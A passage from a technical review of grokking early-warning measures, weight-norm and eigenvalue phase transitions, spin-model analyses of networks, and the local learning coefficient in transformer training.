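Random, unrelated gradients give $D \approx 1$, so ten times as many weights produce avalanches ten times as large. In transformers trained on modular addition, $D$ averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it, so the same increase in weights would make avalanches about 13 times as large before grokking and about 8 times as large after it. Wang had earlier found a change in the opposite direction, from 0.90 to 1.20, on the XOR task in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026). XOR has only four possible inputs and the network trains on all of them, so there is no test set for checking whether $D$ changes before test accuracy.

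### What the lead times measure

Xu's earlier work covered modular arithmetic. The later paper adds two tasks, SCAN and Dyck. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In Dyck, a network trained on only 50 strings of parentheses tracks how deeply the parentheses in a string are nested.

| Measure | Task | Test accuracy that counts as grokking | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
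| Spectral entropy | Addition, $p = 97$ | 99% | 1,020 steps on average |
| Commutator defect | Modular arithmetic, $p = 97$ | 98%, three times running | 600 to 1,600 steps |
| Commutator defect | SCAN | 98%, three times running | 800 to 112,000 steps |
| Commutator defect | Dyck | 98%, three times running | 200 to 65,000 steps |
| ILDR | Multiplication, $p = 97$ | 95% | 500 to 1,300 steps |
| Gradient dimension | Addition, $p = 59$ | 99% | 100 to 200 epochs |

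All these leads are measured to the point when test accuracy is nearly perfect, but accuracy starts rising earlier. In five further runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the ILDR alarm. It was 7 per cent in one run and between 32 and 99 per cent in the other four, while guessing gives about 1 per cent. An alarm set to go off when test accuracy passed 5 per cent might have given nearly as much warning. It would also have needed no extra data, because ILDR already requires test examples with their correct answers.

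Xu's figures show the same problem more directly. For three Dyck runs, the average lead is 4,733 steps under the strict definition in the table. It is 800 steps in Xu's analysis of runs with the same seeds, step size and alarm times under a looser definition, a single reading of 95 per cent. For three SCAN runs, the looser definition reduces the average lead from 5,767 steps to 2,033.

The very long leads come from runs with small step sizes, which take longest to grok. Xu finds that the lead on SCAN grows as the 1.18th power of the grokking time, and concludes that the warning is most useful when training is slow. But if an alarm went off at step 1,000 in every run, whatever the network was doing, its leads on the same eleven SCAN runs would follow a power law with an exponent of 1.21, and the fit would be almost as good ($R^2$ of 0.985, against Xu's 0.990). In the three Dyck runs just mentioned,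 the real alarm went off at step 200 every time, although by the strict definition the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the alarm time could not be used to predict which would generalise first.

ILDR gave earlier warning on harder tasks. Its lead was 2,900 steps on modular division, where grokking took 9,100 steps, and 14,800 on combining permutations of five objects, where grokking took 20,200 (one run each). The lead vanished with more training data. The alarm came 500 steps after grokking at a training share of 40 per cent, and at the same step as grokking at 50 per cent. Golwala's explanation is that when data are plentiful, the classes separate at almost the same time as the network generalises. Another, simpler reason is that the alarm cannot go off before its baseline measurement at step 3,000, and those networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100.

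### Thresholds and forecasts

Golwala and Xu both tested their thresholds on runs they had not used to choose them. Golwala chose the ILDR threshold, 2.5 times the baseline, on one separate seed and kept it for every experiment. Xu applied the same tenfold rule to SCAN and Dyck as to modular arithmetic.

Not every run crossed the entropy threshold of 0.609 before grokking, contrary to what Truong and colleagues claim. They trained ten networks with different seeds on 20 per cent of the pairs. All ten grokked, at step 14,360 on average, and the threshold is their mean entropy at the moment they grokked. The individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Because entropy falls steadily, the network that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached 0.609. The paper also gives the same lead of 1,020 steps for two different rules, crossing 0.609 and a drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps.

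The threshold also varies by task. It was 0.589 for modular multiplication and subtraction and 0.655 for permutations of five objects. On the permutation task, the rule based on a drop of 0.05 gave a warning in only five of ten runs. For a new task, Truong and colleagues recommend finding the threshold from three to five completed runs.

They go further than a yes-or-no alarm and forecast the time left until grokking:

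$$\Delta T = 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

A network at 0.709 should grok in about 5,500 steps, and one at 0.659 in about 1,750. The curve explains 54 per cent of the variation in the remaining time, far more than the size of the weights does, and a forecast for a single run is accurate to within about 6,000 steps either way. When they fitted the curve to nine runs and tested it on the tenth, the average error was 3.2 per cent, or some 460 steps, at the last measurement before grokking. Measurements were 200 steps apart, so a forecast of "by the next measurement" would have been closer. They also report an average warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first forecast within 20 per cent of the correct value, but nobody can identify that forecast during the run.

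The gradient dimension $D$ has a natural threshold at $D = 1$, but it cannot forecast grokking in a single network because it is fitted across networks of several sizes. Those networks grok at very different epochs, and $D$ visibly crosses the threshold only when Wang aligns the runs by their grokking times, not when it is plotted against ordinary training time.

### Interventions

A measure can predict grokking without causing it. To test whether falling entropy helps cause grokking, Truong and colleagues tried to keep entropy high during training. They mixed 10 per cent of another example's activity into each example's own, and averaged the loss with and without the mixing. Grokking came about 5,000 steps later on average (p = 0.044). In a larger experiment, they also rescaled the weights to match the overall size of those in ordinary runs. Of 30 networks, 28 grokked, taking about 8,300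 steps longer than the ordinary networks. Truong and colleagues conclude that entropy, not the size of the weights, is the main cause of the delay.

The second experiment is good evidence against an explanation based on weight size alone. It is weaker evidence for entropy, because the mixing also makes the network produce the right answer from slightly wrong activity, which could slow learning for other reasons. Truong and colleagues acknowledge such side effects and don't make a full causal claim. They also report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below 0.609, yet all ten networks in the first experiment eventually grokked, so crossing that threshold can't be necessary for grokking.

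Xu's interventions are based on the observation that a network's weights move mostly in one direction during grokking. On modular arithmetic, that direction accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variation along the weights' path. Some interventions removed or penalised the part of the gradient perpendicular to the main directions of movement, and others pushed the weights in ways meant to increase the defect.

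| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large push | No effect | No grokking | About 50% faster |
| Repeated small noise | No effect | About 32% faster | About 40% faster |
| Removing the perpendicular part | No grokking | 2.3 times as long | About 50% slower |
| Penalising the perpendicular part | No grokking | No grokking | Slower |

(On SCAN, Xu compares the noisy runs with the fastest ordinary run, which took 9,500 steps. They took 8,500, which is only 11 per cent faster. Both SCAN figures in the table would fit an ordinary run of about 12,500 steps.)

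Xu concludes that movement perpendicular to the main path is necessary for grokking on all three tasks, although on Dyck the networks still grokked with little of it. The result is clearest for modular arithmetic, where suppressing that movement prevented grokking and boosting the curvature did not make grokking happen sooner. A network that can move its weights in only a few directions may be unable to reach the general solution, whatever the curvature. The experiment therefore shows that the network needs to move in the perpendicular directions, but not that high curvature causes it to generalise.

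Golwala changed the step size or weight decay when the ILDR alarm went off. Raising either one made grokking happen roughly 600 steps earlier on average. Cutting the weight decay to a tenth delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to step 16,300, and cutting the step size to a tenth prevented it in two of three runs within the 20,000 steps allowed. None of these changes acts on ILDR directly, and weight decay and step size affect grokking anyway. Golwala did not test the same changes at other times, so the results don't show whether making them at the alarm mattered.

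### Alarms without grokking

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that set off the alarm among those that never grok. Measuring it takes a good number of failures, and these experiments have few. All ten of Truong and colleagues' ordinary runs grokked, as did all eight in Golwala's main experiment. In Xu's experiments, 12 of 13 SCAN runs and 15 of 16 Dyck runs grokked. (One of the 12 grokked without any alarm, so the measure can also miss.)

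Truong and colleagues report one clear false alarm. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention, on addition with 41 numbers. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. The activity had become concentrated in a few directions, but it had almost no correlation with the frequencies of the circular solution. Low entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is using the right directions.

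Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but by this Xu means that none of the six grokked. A false positive would be an alarm in one of those runs, and Xu does not report whether their defect stayed low. There is reason to doubt that it did, because on modular arithmetic the curvature of networks that never grokked still grew by a factor of 30 to 50. The alarm requires growth by a factor of 10, so only its other condition, a defect above 20, could have prevented it from triggering.

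Wang compares networks that grokked with a pool of networks of the same design that did not. At epoch 100, $D$ was about 1.02 for the networks that grokked and about 1.75 for those that failed, which stayed above 1. $D$ does differ between the two groups, but this comparison gives no error rate for individual runs. The successful group also includes only six chosen widths, while the other includes every available width. This matters because $D$ depends on how avalanches change with size.

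None of the four measures therefore has a known false-alarm rate. A good way to find one would be to use runs in which chance decides whether a network groks. In Opus and Lu's runs on 30 per cent of the pairs, for example, some networks grokked in the time allowed and others did not, even though they had the same design, data and settings. An alarm with a threshold fixed beforehand that predicted which of these networks would grok in that time would be much more convincing than one that always precedes grokking in networks that always grok.

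### Slowing down as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists have tried for years to use critical slowing down as a general warning of abrupt change. They usually look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation (each value resembling the one before it more closely) in a series of measurements. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, describe the record as mixed. Researchers may have misclassified some abrupt shifts as critical transitions, and similar trends can appear in systems that never change state.

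Their own example is the collapse of honey-bee colonies. Mathematical models of a colony have a critical point, at which foraging bees die too fast for the colony to survive, and recovery slows as the colony approaches it. In simulations with frequent measurements, signs of this slowing became statistically detectable after about 1,600 days. With a year of data, which is more realistic for a hive, no lasting signal appeared however often they sampled.

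They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. They scored each indicator by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen collapsing colony as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An indicator that does no better than guessing scores 0.5.

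| Indicator | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a colony collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy colonies. Average temperature did slightly better. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, and temperature measures a colony's strength only indirectly. But without the five surviving hives for comparison, the rising curves would have looked like successful warnings. Most of the grokking experiments lack a similar comparison with runs that never grok.

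The four grokking measures do not test for critical slowing down, since none records how long a network takes to recover from a small disturbance. Truong and colleagues mention critical slowing down in connection with their forecasting formula, but in that formula the approach to the threshold speeds up. Going from 0.10 to 0.05 above the threshold takes about 3,700 steps, and the remaining 0.05 takes only 1,750. The slow learning that Montanari and Wang found just above their critical number of examples is closer to critical slowing down, but it concerns the amount of data, not the approach to a change within one run.

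Golwala reports what looks like the other symptom, a 1,696-fold drop in the variance of ILDR after grokking in one long run. The variance probably rose instead. The scatter relative to the mean only halved, from 122 to 62 per cent, and ILDR rises at grokking. If its mean more than doubled, the variance must have increased.

A fairly simple direct test would be to save copies of a network at several points on the plateau, shift the weights of each copy by the same small amount, and time how long the loss or the entropy takes to return to its earlier course. The test might not show a signal, though. If grokking is a first-order transition, it may give little or no warning of this kind. Also, the data and the weight decay stay fixed in an ordinary run, so no control parameter drifts towards a critical value the way mortality does in a bee colony approaching collapse.

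## Weight norms and outlying eigenvalues

The four measures in the previous section all need data, either to produce activity inside the network or to compute gradients. Researchers can compute other measures from the weights alone. An average over the weights does not work as an order parameter because it depends on the order and signs of the hidden units, but some other quantities depend on neither. Theorists have worked out two kinds in detail: the overall size of the weights, and eigenvalues of a weight matrix that are separate from the rest.

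### Weight decay and the all-zero solution

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, while the training examples pull the weights away from it. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) studies how the best possible weights change as the decay gets stronger. Its order parameter is the norm of the last layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) divided by the layer's width. When this is zero, the network outputs zero for every input and has learned nothing. Ziyin and Ueda prove that how the order parameter reaches zero depends on the number of layers.

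A chain of single weights is enough to see why. Suppose the input is 1 and the correct output is also 1. A network with two layers of weights then outputs the product of two numbers. Weight decay favours equal weights, because 1 × 1 and 2 × ½ give the same product but their squares add up to 2 and 4.25. If both weights are $u$ and the strength of the decay is $g$, training has to minimise

$$(1-u^2)^2 + 2g\,u^2.$$

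At the minimum, the product $u^2$ equals $1-g$ for $g \le 1$ and zero for larger $g$, so it falls to zero continuously. Expanding the expression gives Landau's free energy for a continuous transition, with $2(g-1)$ as the coefficient of $u^2$.

With three layers the expression is

$$(1-u^3)^2 + 3g\,u^2.$$

Now the product $u^3$ falls from 1 to 0.5 as $g$ rises to about 0.397, where it drops abruptly to zero. For small weights, fitting the example reduces the loss by about $2u^3$, while the decay adds a penalty of $3gu^2$. However weak the decay, the penalty is larger when $u$ is small enough, so $u = 0$ is always a local minimum. The minimum at nonzero $u$ therefore cannot merge with it gradually, and the transition is first-order.

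| Layers of weights | Decay $g$ at which zero becomes the best solution | Product just below that value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.89 |

The pattern in the table agrees with the general theorems. Ziyin and Ueda prove that linear regression has no transition, networks with one hidden layer have a continuous transition, and networks with two or more have a first-order transition. In the limit of infinite depth, any weight decay makes the all-zero solution the best.

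Three layers also produce hysteresis. As $g$ rises, the outer valley exists until $g = 0.472$, where the product is 0.25. As $g$ falls, the valley at zero never disappears. At $g = 0.1$, a network near zero could reduce its loss from 1 to 0.29, but it would first have to cross a ridge 0.001 high. Ziyin and Ueda saw the same dependence on the starting point in networks with two hidden layers. Over a wide range of decay strengths, networks that started with weights of typical size 0.3 learned, while those that started at 0.01 stayed near zero.

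The proofs cover linear networks, whose units pass on weighted sums unchanged. In simulations of these networks, the transition occurred at a decay strength of about 0.45 with one hidden layer, close to the predicted value, and at about 0.15 with two. Networks of tanh units, which are nearly linear for small inputs, showed the same two kinds of transition. The theory may not apply to units that turn negative inputs into zero, because their response has a kink at the all-zero solution.

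Ziyin and Ueda take the temperature to zero, so the network sits exactly at the lowest loss. The position of that minimum can jump even in a network with only one weight. These transitions are therefore singular at any width, unlike those of a finite magnet, and comparing several widths is not a useful test here.

Their formal definition of an order parameter is surprisingly weak. It requires only that some function of the quantity and the decay strength has the same minimum as the full loss, so taken literally, any quantity qualifies, because the function could ignore it. An explicit formula is the more substantial result. It relies on an earlier proof that all the best solutions lie along a line and that the last layer's norm gives the position on it. Another layer's norm would work equally well.

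Ziyin and Ueda use the result to explain posterior collapse. Bayesian learning starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights that expresses expectations before seeing any data, and updates it to a posterior. The posterior has collapsed if it is the same as the prior, which means the model has learned nothing from the data. Weight decay corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. When the decay is strong enough, the all-zero weights are the most probable after training, as they were before. This shows that the two distributions have the same peak, but not that they are identical. Ziyin and Ueda suggest a penalty that grows as a higher power of the norm. For the three-layer chain this would be $u^4$, which is less than the gain of $2u^3$ when $u$ is small. In their experiment this penalty removed the all-zero phase, although networks still took a long time to move away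 from zero.

The norm separates a network that has learned something from one that has learned nothing, but it cannot do much more. A network that has memorised its training examples also has a nonzero norm, so this order parameter wouldn't distinguish a network before grokking from one after it.

### A signal in a random matrix

The norm of a weight matrix captures only part of the information in it. Before training, the matrix's entries are random numbers. Training adds nonrandom structure, and the eigenvalues can show when that structure has become large enough to detect.

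An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Take a large symmetric matrix with $n$ rows whose entries are independent random numbers of typical size $1/\sqrt n$. Its eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2, which physicists call the bulk. Now add a signal of strength $\theta$ along one direction $v$. On its own, the signal would have a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to $\theta$. One might expect the sum to show some trace of even a weak signal, but for $\theta$ below 1 the largest eigenvalue stays at 2 and its eigenvector has no overlap with $v$ as $n$ goes to infinity. Above 1, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk:

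$$\lambda = \theta + \frac{1}{\theta}, \qquad q^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{\theta^2},$$

where $q$ is the overlap between its eigenvector and $v$.

| Signal strength $\theta$ | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

This is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. The squared overlap is its order parameter, and it grows from zero without a jump. In a matrix with 100 rows, the edge of the bulk varies by several hundredths between random draws, so nobody could recognise the eigenvalue of 2.01 as an outlier, though the one at 3.33 would be obvious.

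### Outliers that appear during training

Weight matrices are usually not symmetric, so physicists study the product $WW^T$ of the matrix with its transpose. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, tracked the eigenvalues of this product in a small tanh network, the student, that learned from a teacher network of the same design. The student shared the teacher's first and last layers and learned only the 16 × 32 matrix between them. The researchers varied the variance of this matrix's initial weights and the ratio of step size to batch size, which acts as a temperature because large steps based on few examples make training noisier.

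With small starting weights and low noise, the eigenvalues moved to the teacher's values and the test loss became very small. With high noise, they spread out and kept growing. With large starting weights, they covered a huge range from the beginning and barely moved, because tanh units with large inputs hardly respond to changes in their weights. The loss is high in both failed regimes, but one can tell them apart by comparing the last hidden layer's activity before and after training. The activity stays similar when the starting weights are large, but quickly stops resembling its initial state when the noise is high.

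Park and colleagues call these regimes phases, but write that the choice of order parameter is "not obvious". They used a single network size, and note that a test on several sizes would first need the correct thermodynamic limit. They and two physicists from Rome supplied both an order parameter and a thermodynamic limit for a simpler case in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (June 2026).

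In that case the student is a single matrix $W$ with no hidden layer. The teacher's matrix $W^*$ contains just one signal, and the number of examples is infinite. Each training step with step size $\epsilon$ moves the student a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining way to the teacher, so after $t$ steps

$$W_t = (1-\epsilon)^t\,W_0 + \left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right]W^*.$$

The random starting matrix shrinks while the signal grows. An outlier appears at the time

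$$t_c = -\frac{\ln\left(1+r^{1/4}\sigma_W\right)}{\ln(1-\epsilon)},$$

where $r$ is the number of rows divided by the number of columns and $\sigma_W$ sets the size of the starting weights. For $r = 0.5$, $\sigma_W = 1$ and a step size of 0.01, this is just before step 61. Their formula for the overlap, together with the loss, then gives:

| Step | Loss, as a share of its starting value | Squared overlap with the teacher's signal |
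|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The loss falls by the same factor at every step and has no kink at $t_c$, by which time it has already dropped by 70 per cent. The outlier therefore marks the point at which an observer could read the signal from the student's weights, with no abrupt change in the student's performance. The overlap is thus a different kind of measure from those in grokking, where there was a visible jump in test accuracy to explain.

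The size test was convincing for this model. The Binder analysis of matrices with 128 to 1,024 rows at a fixed $r$ gave a critical step size that matched the calculated value. The outlier is less reliable with a finite number of examples. At one example per input, it exists only for a limited range of step sizes, and larger steps return it to the bulk because they also enlarge the random part. For networks with hidden layers or nonlinear units, the calculation covers only the first training step and, in deeper networks, only the first layer.

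Nobody knows the teacher's signal in a realistic task, so the five physicists instead measure a self-overlap, which compares the leading eigenvectors of students trained from different random starts. In the simple model, the overlap between two students is about the square of each student's overlap with the teacher. The self-overlap works like the overlap between two copies of a spin glass. It also avoids having to match hidden units, as long as the eigenvectors are directions in the space of inputs, because swapping two hidden units swaps two rows of the first weight matrix and leaves those directions unchanged.

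### A network as a magnet

Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024) model the whole network as a magnet in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*. Each unit becomes an Ising spin, and each weight becomes the coupling between two spins in neighbouring layers. The weights at any point in training then define a magnet that physicists can study at any temperature, although the network itself has no such temperature. The magnet's melting temperature is the temperature at which the spins first settle into a frozen pattern on cooling.

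Before training the couplings are random, and Barney and colleagues prove that the magnet is a layered spin glass. If all layers have the same width and the $L$ weight matrices have entries of variance $C$ divided by that width, the melting temperature is

$$T_c = \sqrt{2C\cos\frac{\pi}{L+2}}.$$

For $C = 1$, it rises from 1 with a single weight matrix towards 1.41 in a very deep network.

After training, there is no longer an ensemble of random couplings to average over, so the analysis uses the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations, which apply to a single set of couplings. These resemble the mean-field equation for an ordinary magnet, but with a separate average for every spin and a correction that removes each spin's influence on itself. Above the melting temperature, the only solution has every average at zero. Near that temperature, the equations become linear, and the eigenvalues of a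 single matrix show where other solutions appear.

Barney and colleagues applied this to networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. In the untrained network, many solutions appeared together at the melting temperature, as in a glass. Early in training, a few eigenvalues separated from the bulk. From then on, only one frozen pattern and its mirror image appeared at the transition. They call this state hidden order.

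The melting temperature also rose. In the standard network it at first grew roughly as the 0.19th power of training time, so doubling the training time raised it by about 14 per cent. Around the time the error rate levelled off, the growth slowed to roughly the 0.07th power, or about 5 per cent per doubling. With the learning rate reduced a hundredfold, the temperature stayed nearly constant for several epochs, then started to rise at roughly the same time as the leading eigenvalue separated from the others.

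The melting temperature can rise without any increase in order. Doubling every weight doubles the temperature, yet a ReLU network without biases would still classify each image as it did before. In these experiments, though, the bulk of the couplings' eigenvalues kept its shape while a few outliers grew, so a general increase in the weights cannot be the main cause. The leading eigenvalue's relative distance from the rest is a more useful signal than the temperature because doubling all the weights does not change it.

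### Structure without a known function

Barney and colleagues speculate that the hidden order encodes the task of classifying digits. Training certainly produces the pattern, but both the labels and regularities in the inputs affect training, and either can produce an outlying eigenvalue.

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* shows the difference in an experiment with photographs of faces. Networks with one hidden layer were trained to predict people's ages, using many combinations of step size and starting variance. When the steps were small and the starting weights large, the leading directions of the first weight matrix agreed across random starts no better than random directions would. At intermediate settings, where the test loss was lowest, the networks shared a set of directions that looked like facial features.

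With larger steps, training still converged, but to a worse solution. The networks again shared a leading direction, so the self-overlap alone would have been evidence of learning, but what they had learned had little to do with age. Their leading directions closely matched the principal components of the photographs, the directions along which the images vary most. This can happen because each training step changes the first layer by an error multiplied by an input, so even random errors produce the largest changes along those directions.

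Agreement between seeds therefore rules out chance, but the networks could still agree because they respond to the photographs in the same way. One possible control is to repeat the training with the ages shuffled differently for each seed. Any direction the networks still shared would come from the images, not from their relation to age.

Even a direction that depends on the correct answers may serve several abilities, or only part of one. The leading direction in a language model's weight matrix might help with grammar, arithmetic and much else, but researchers can't tell which from its eigenvalue. To find out, they have to remove the direction from the matrix and see which of the model's answers change.

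## The local learning coefficient and stages of transformer training

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the loss constrains a network's weights, whereas norms and eigenvalues describe the weights whether or not the network's performance depends on them. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many sets of weights compute the same function. Researchers estimate the LLC at intervals during training and use the curve to divide training into stages. This doesn't require a teacher network or a known solution, so in principle it can be done for any network.

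### Counting the directions that matter

The earlier network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that has to reproduce its input has a loss proportional to $(1-ab)^2$, which is zero everywhere on the curve $ab = 1$. From the point $a = b = 1$, a small move along the curve leaves the loss at zero, while a small move across it raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance. Classical statistics assumes that the loss rises in every direction from a single best set of weights. Models that break this assumption, including almost all neural networks, are called singular.

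The LLC makes the count of directions precise. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that is often 1. In the example, the nearly optimal weights form a strip around the curve. Its width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give other examples, and most of those below are theirs.

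| Loss near the minimum | LLC | How much $V$ shrinks when $\epsilon$ falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| $w_1^2$ ($w_2$ has no effect) | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| $w_1^2\,w_2^4$ | 1/4 | About 10-fold |

A direction along which the loss rises as a square adds 1/2 to the LLC, one along which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and one that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A network with $d$ weights therefore has an LLC of at most $d/2$. Steepness doesn't change the LLC, so the valley $100w_1^2 + 100w_2^2$ also has an LLC of 1. It is much narrower than the first valley in the table, but its volume shrinks at the same rate.

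*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a smooth change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. The LLC is therefore unaffected by the redundancies that ruled out the average weight and the sum of squared weights as order parameters.

### Loss against complexity

The LLC matters in Bayesian learning because it helps decide which solution has the most probability. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of a set of weights is proportional to $e^{-nL}$ times its prior probability, where $L$ is the average loss per example (here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data). To compare two solutions, we add up the probability in the region around each. Weights whose loss exceeds the local minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute little, so the total is roughly $e^{-nL}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which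 is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy of the region,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n + c,$$

with a different constant $c$. Most of the posterior probability lies in the region with the lowest free energy.

The first term grows faster than the second. A solution with a small LLC can therefore win when there are few examples, even if its loss is higher, but a solution with a lower loss wins once there are enough. If two solutions have equal losses, the one with the smaller LLC wins, as *Patterning* (2026) points out.

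Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this on a network small enough for them to calculate both numbers. The network must reproduce six inputs after compressing them into two hidden units. Only one input is nonzero in each example. The two weights connecting each input to the hidden units form an arrow in a plane, and the network can represent more than two inputs by spreading the arrows out. Negative biases suppress most of the interference between neighbouring arrows.

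Some of the solutions are regular polygons. In the 6-gon, the arrows point to the corners of a hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, so 17 directions are constrained and the LLC is half that, 8.5. The 5-gon also leaves the ignored input's two weights and bias free, so it has 14 constrained directions and an LLC of 7. Its loss is 0.06874, compared with 0.04819 for the 6-gon.

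Without the constants, the two free energies are equal when

$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n,$$

which gives $n \approx 445$. But the constants matter here. Chen and colleagues use a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, which favours the 5-gon because its weights are smaller. This adds about 2.75 to the free energy of the 6-gon relative to that of the 5-gon, and moves the predicted switch to 601 examples.

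| Examples | $F$ of the 5-gon, no constant | $F$ of the 6-gon, no constant | 6-gon minus 5-gon | The same, with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 601 | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 | −10.2 | −7.4 |

Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for different amounts of data, with ten datasets for each, and counted the corners of the polygon in each sample. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples, so the corrected prediction was good and the simple one was about a quarter too low. (The prediction uses the whole squared error as the loss. The probability model that Chen and colleagues write down has half the squared error in its exponent, and with that factor the formula would give about 1,300. The agreement therefore depends on the sampler having used the whole error.)

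The switch is gradual. According to the formula, the odds go from 9 to 1 in favour of the 5-gon at about 480 examples to 9 to 1 against it at about 720. If the differences in loss, LLC and prior were all 100 times as large, as they might be in a much bigger network, the same change would take only two or three examples. Transitions in magnets sharpen with size in the same way, but Chen and colleagues tested only small versions of this network.

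### Transitions in data and in training time

Chen and colleagues call the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon a Bayesian transition because it happens as the amount of data increases. Most people who train networks instead see what Chen and colleagues call a dynamical transition, in which the amount of data is fixed, and the loss stays on a plateau and then drops as the weights move from one solution to another.

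To compare the two, they trained the same network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started some runs near a 4-gon so that training would pass through solutions with a high loss. The plateaus in the loss corresponded to polygons they had already classified, and each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. Transitions were fairly rare even with this choice of starting point. The paper shows seven runs with a transition, out of 30 seeds.

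"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes that every dynamical transition has a "Bayesian antecedent", meaning that the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. The experiments showed eight kinds of dynamical transition, and the calculations support an antecedent for six. For the other two, the switch would come at so few examples that the formula used in the calculations is unreliable. A transition in the posterior does not always have a counterpart in training. The change from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest transition in the posterior, never appeared during training.

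This link is fairly weak, because the hypothesis rules out little more than transitions that lower both the loss and the LLC. If a transition lowers the loss and raises the LLC, the two free energies must cross at some $n$ unless the constants prevent it. The hypothesis doesn't require that $n$ to be related to the number of examples used in training. Some runs moved from the 5-gon to a variant with a positive bias on the ignored input, which has a loss of 0.06180 and an LLC of 8.5. The formula puts the crossing at about 1,600 examples, but these runs had only 1,000. At 1,000 examples, the variant has about one-thirtieth of the 5-gon's posterior probability.

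### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a transformer by counting free directions. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator that works by moving the weights at random and seeing how much the loss rises:

1. Start a sampler at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. At each step, move the weights down the slope of the loss on a small batch, pull them back towards $w^*$, and add random noise.
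3. Average the loss over all the weights the sampler visits.
4. Subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$, where $\beta$ is an inverse temperature that sets how strongly the sampler prefers a low loss.

In symbols,

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\langle L\rangle - L(w^*)\right).$$

The multiplication works because the sampler's average excess loss is $\lambda/(n\beta)$ when the volume of nearly optimal weights follows the power law. If few directions affect the loss, most random moves barely raise it and the excess is small. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the LLC can reveal differences in complexity between models with similar training losses.

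The estimate is best used to compare networks or checkpoints, because its absolute value can be wrong. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which has about 3 million weights, the LLC could be as high as 1.5 million. But with their setting of $n\beta \approx 21.7$, the estimate would be at most 185 even if the sampled networks guessed at random among the model's 5,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some of the 4-gons, although the LLC is positive by definition. The estimates were still in the correct order.

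### Ten stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers and estimated the LLC throughout training. One was a language model with two attention layers. The other, with about 50,000 weights, learned in-context linear regression. In this task, each sequence contains input-output pairs that follow a noisy linear rule, and the rule changes from one sequence to the next. The model must infer the rule from the earlier pairs and apply it to a new input.

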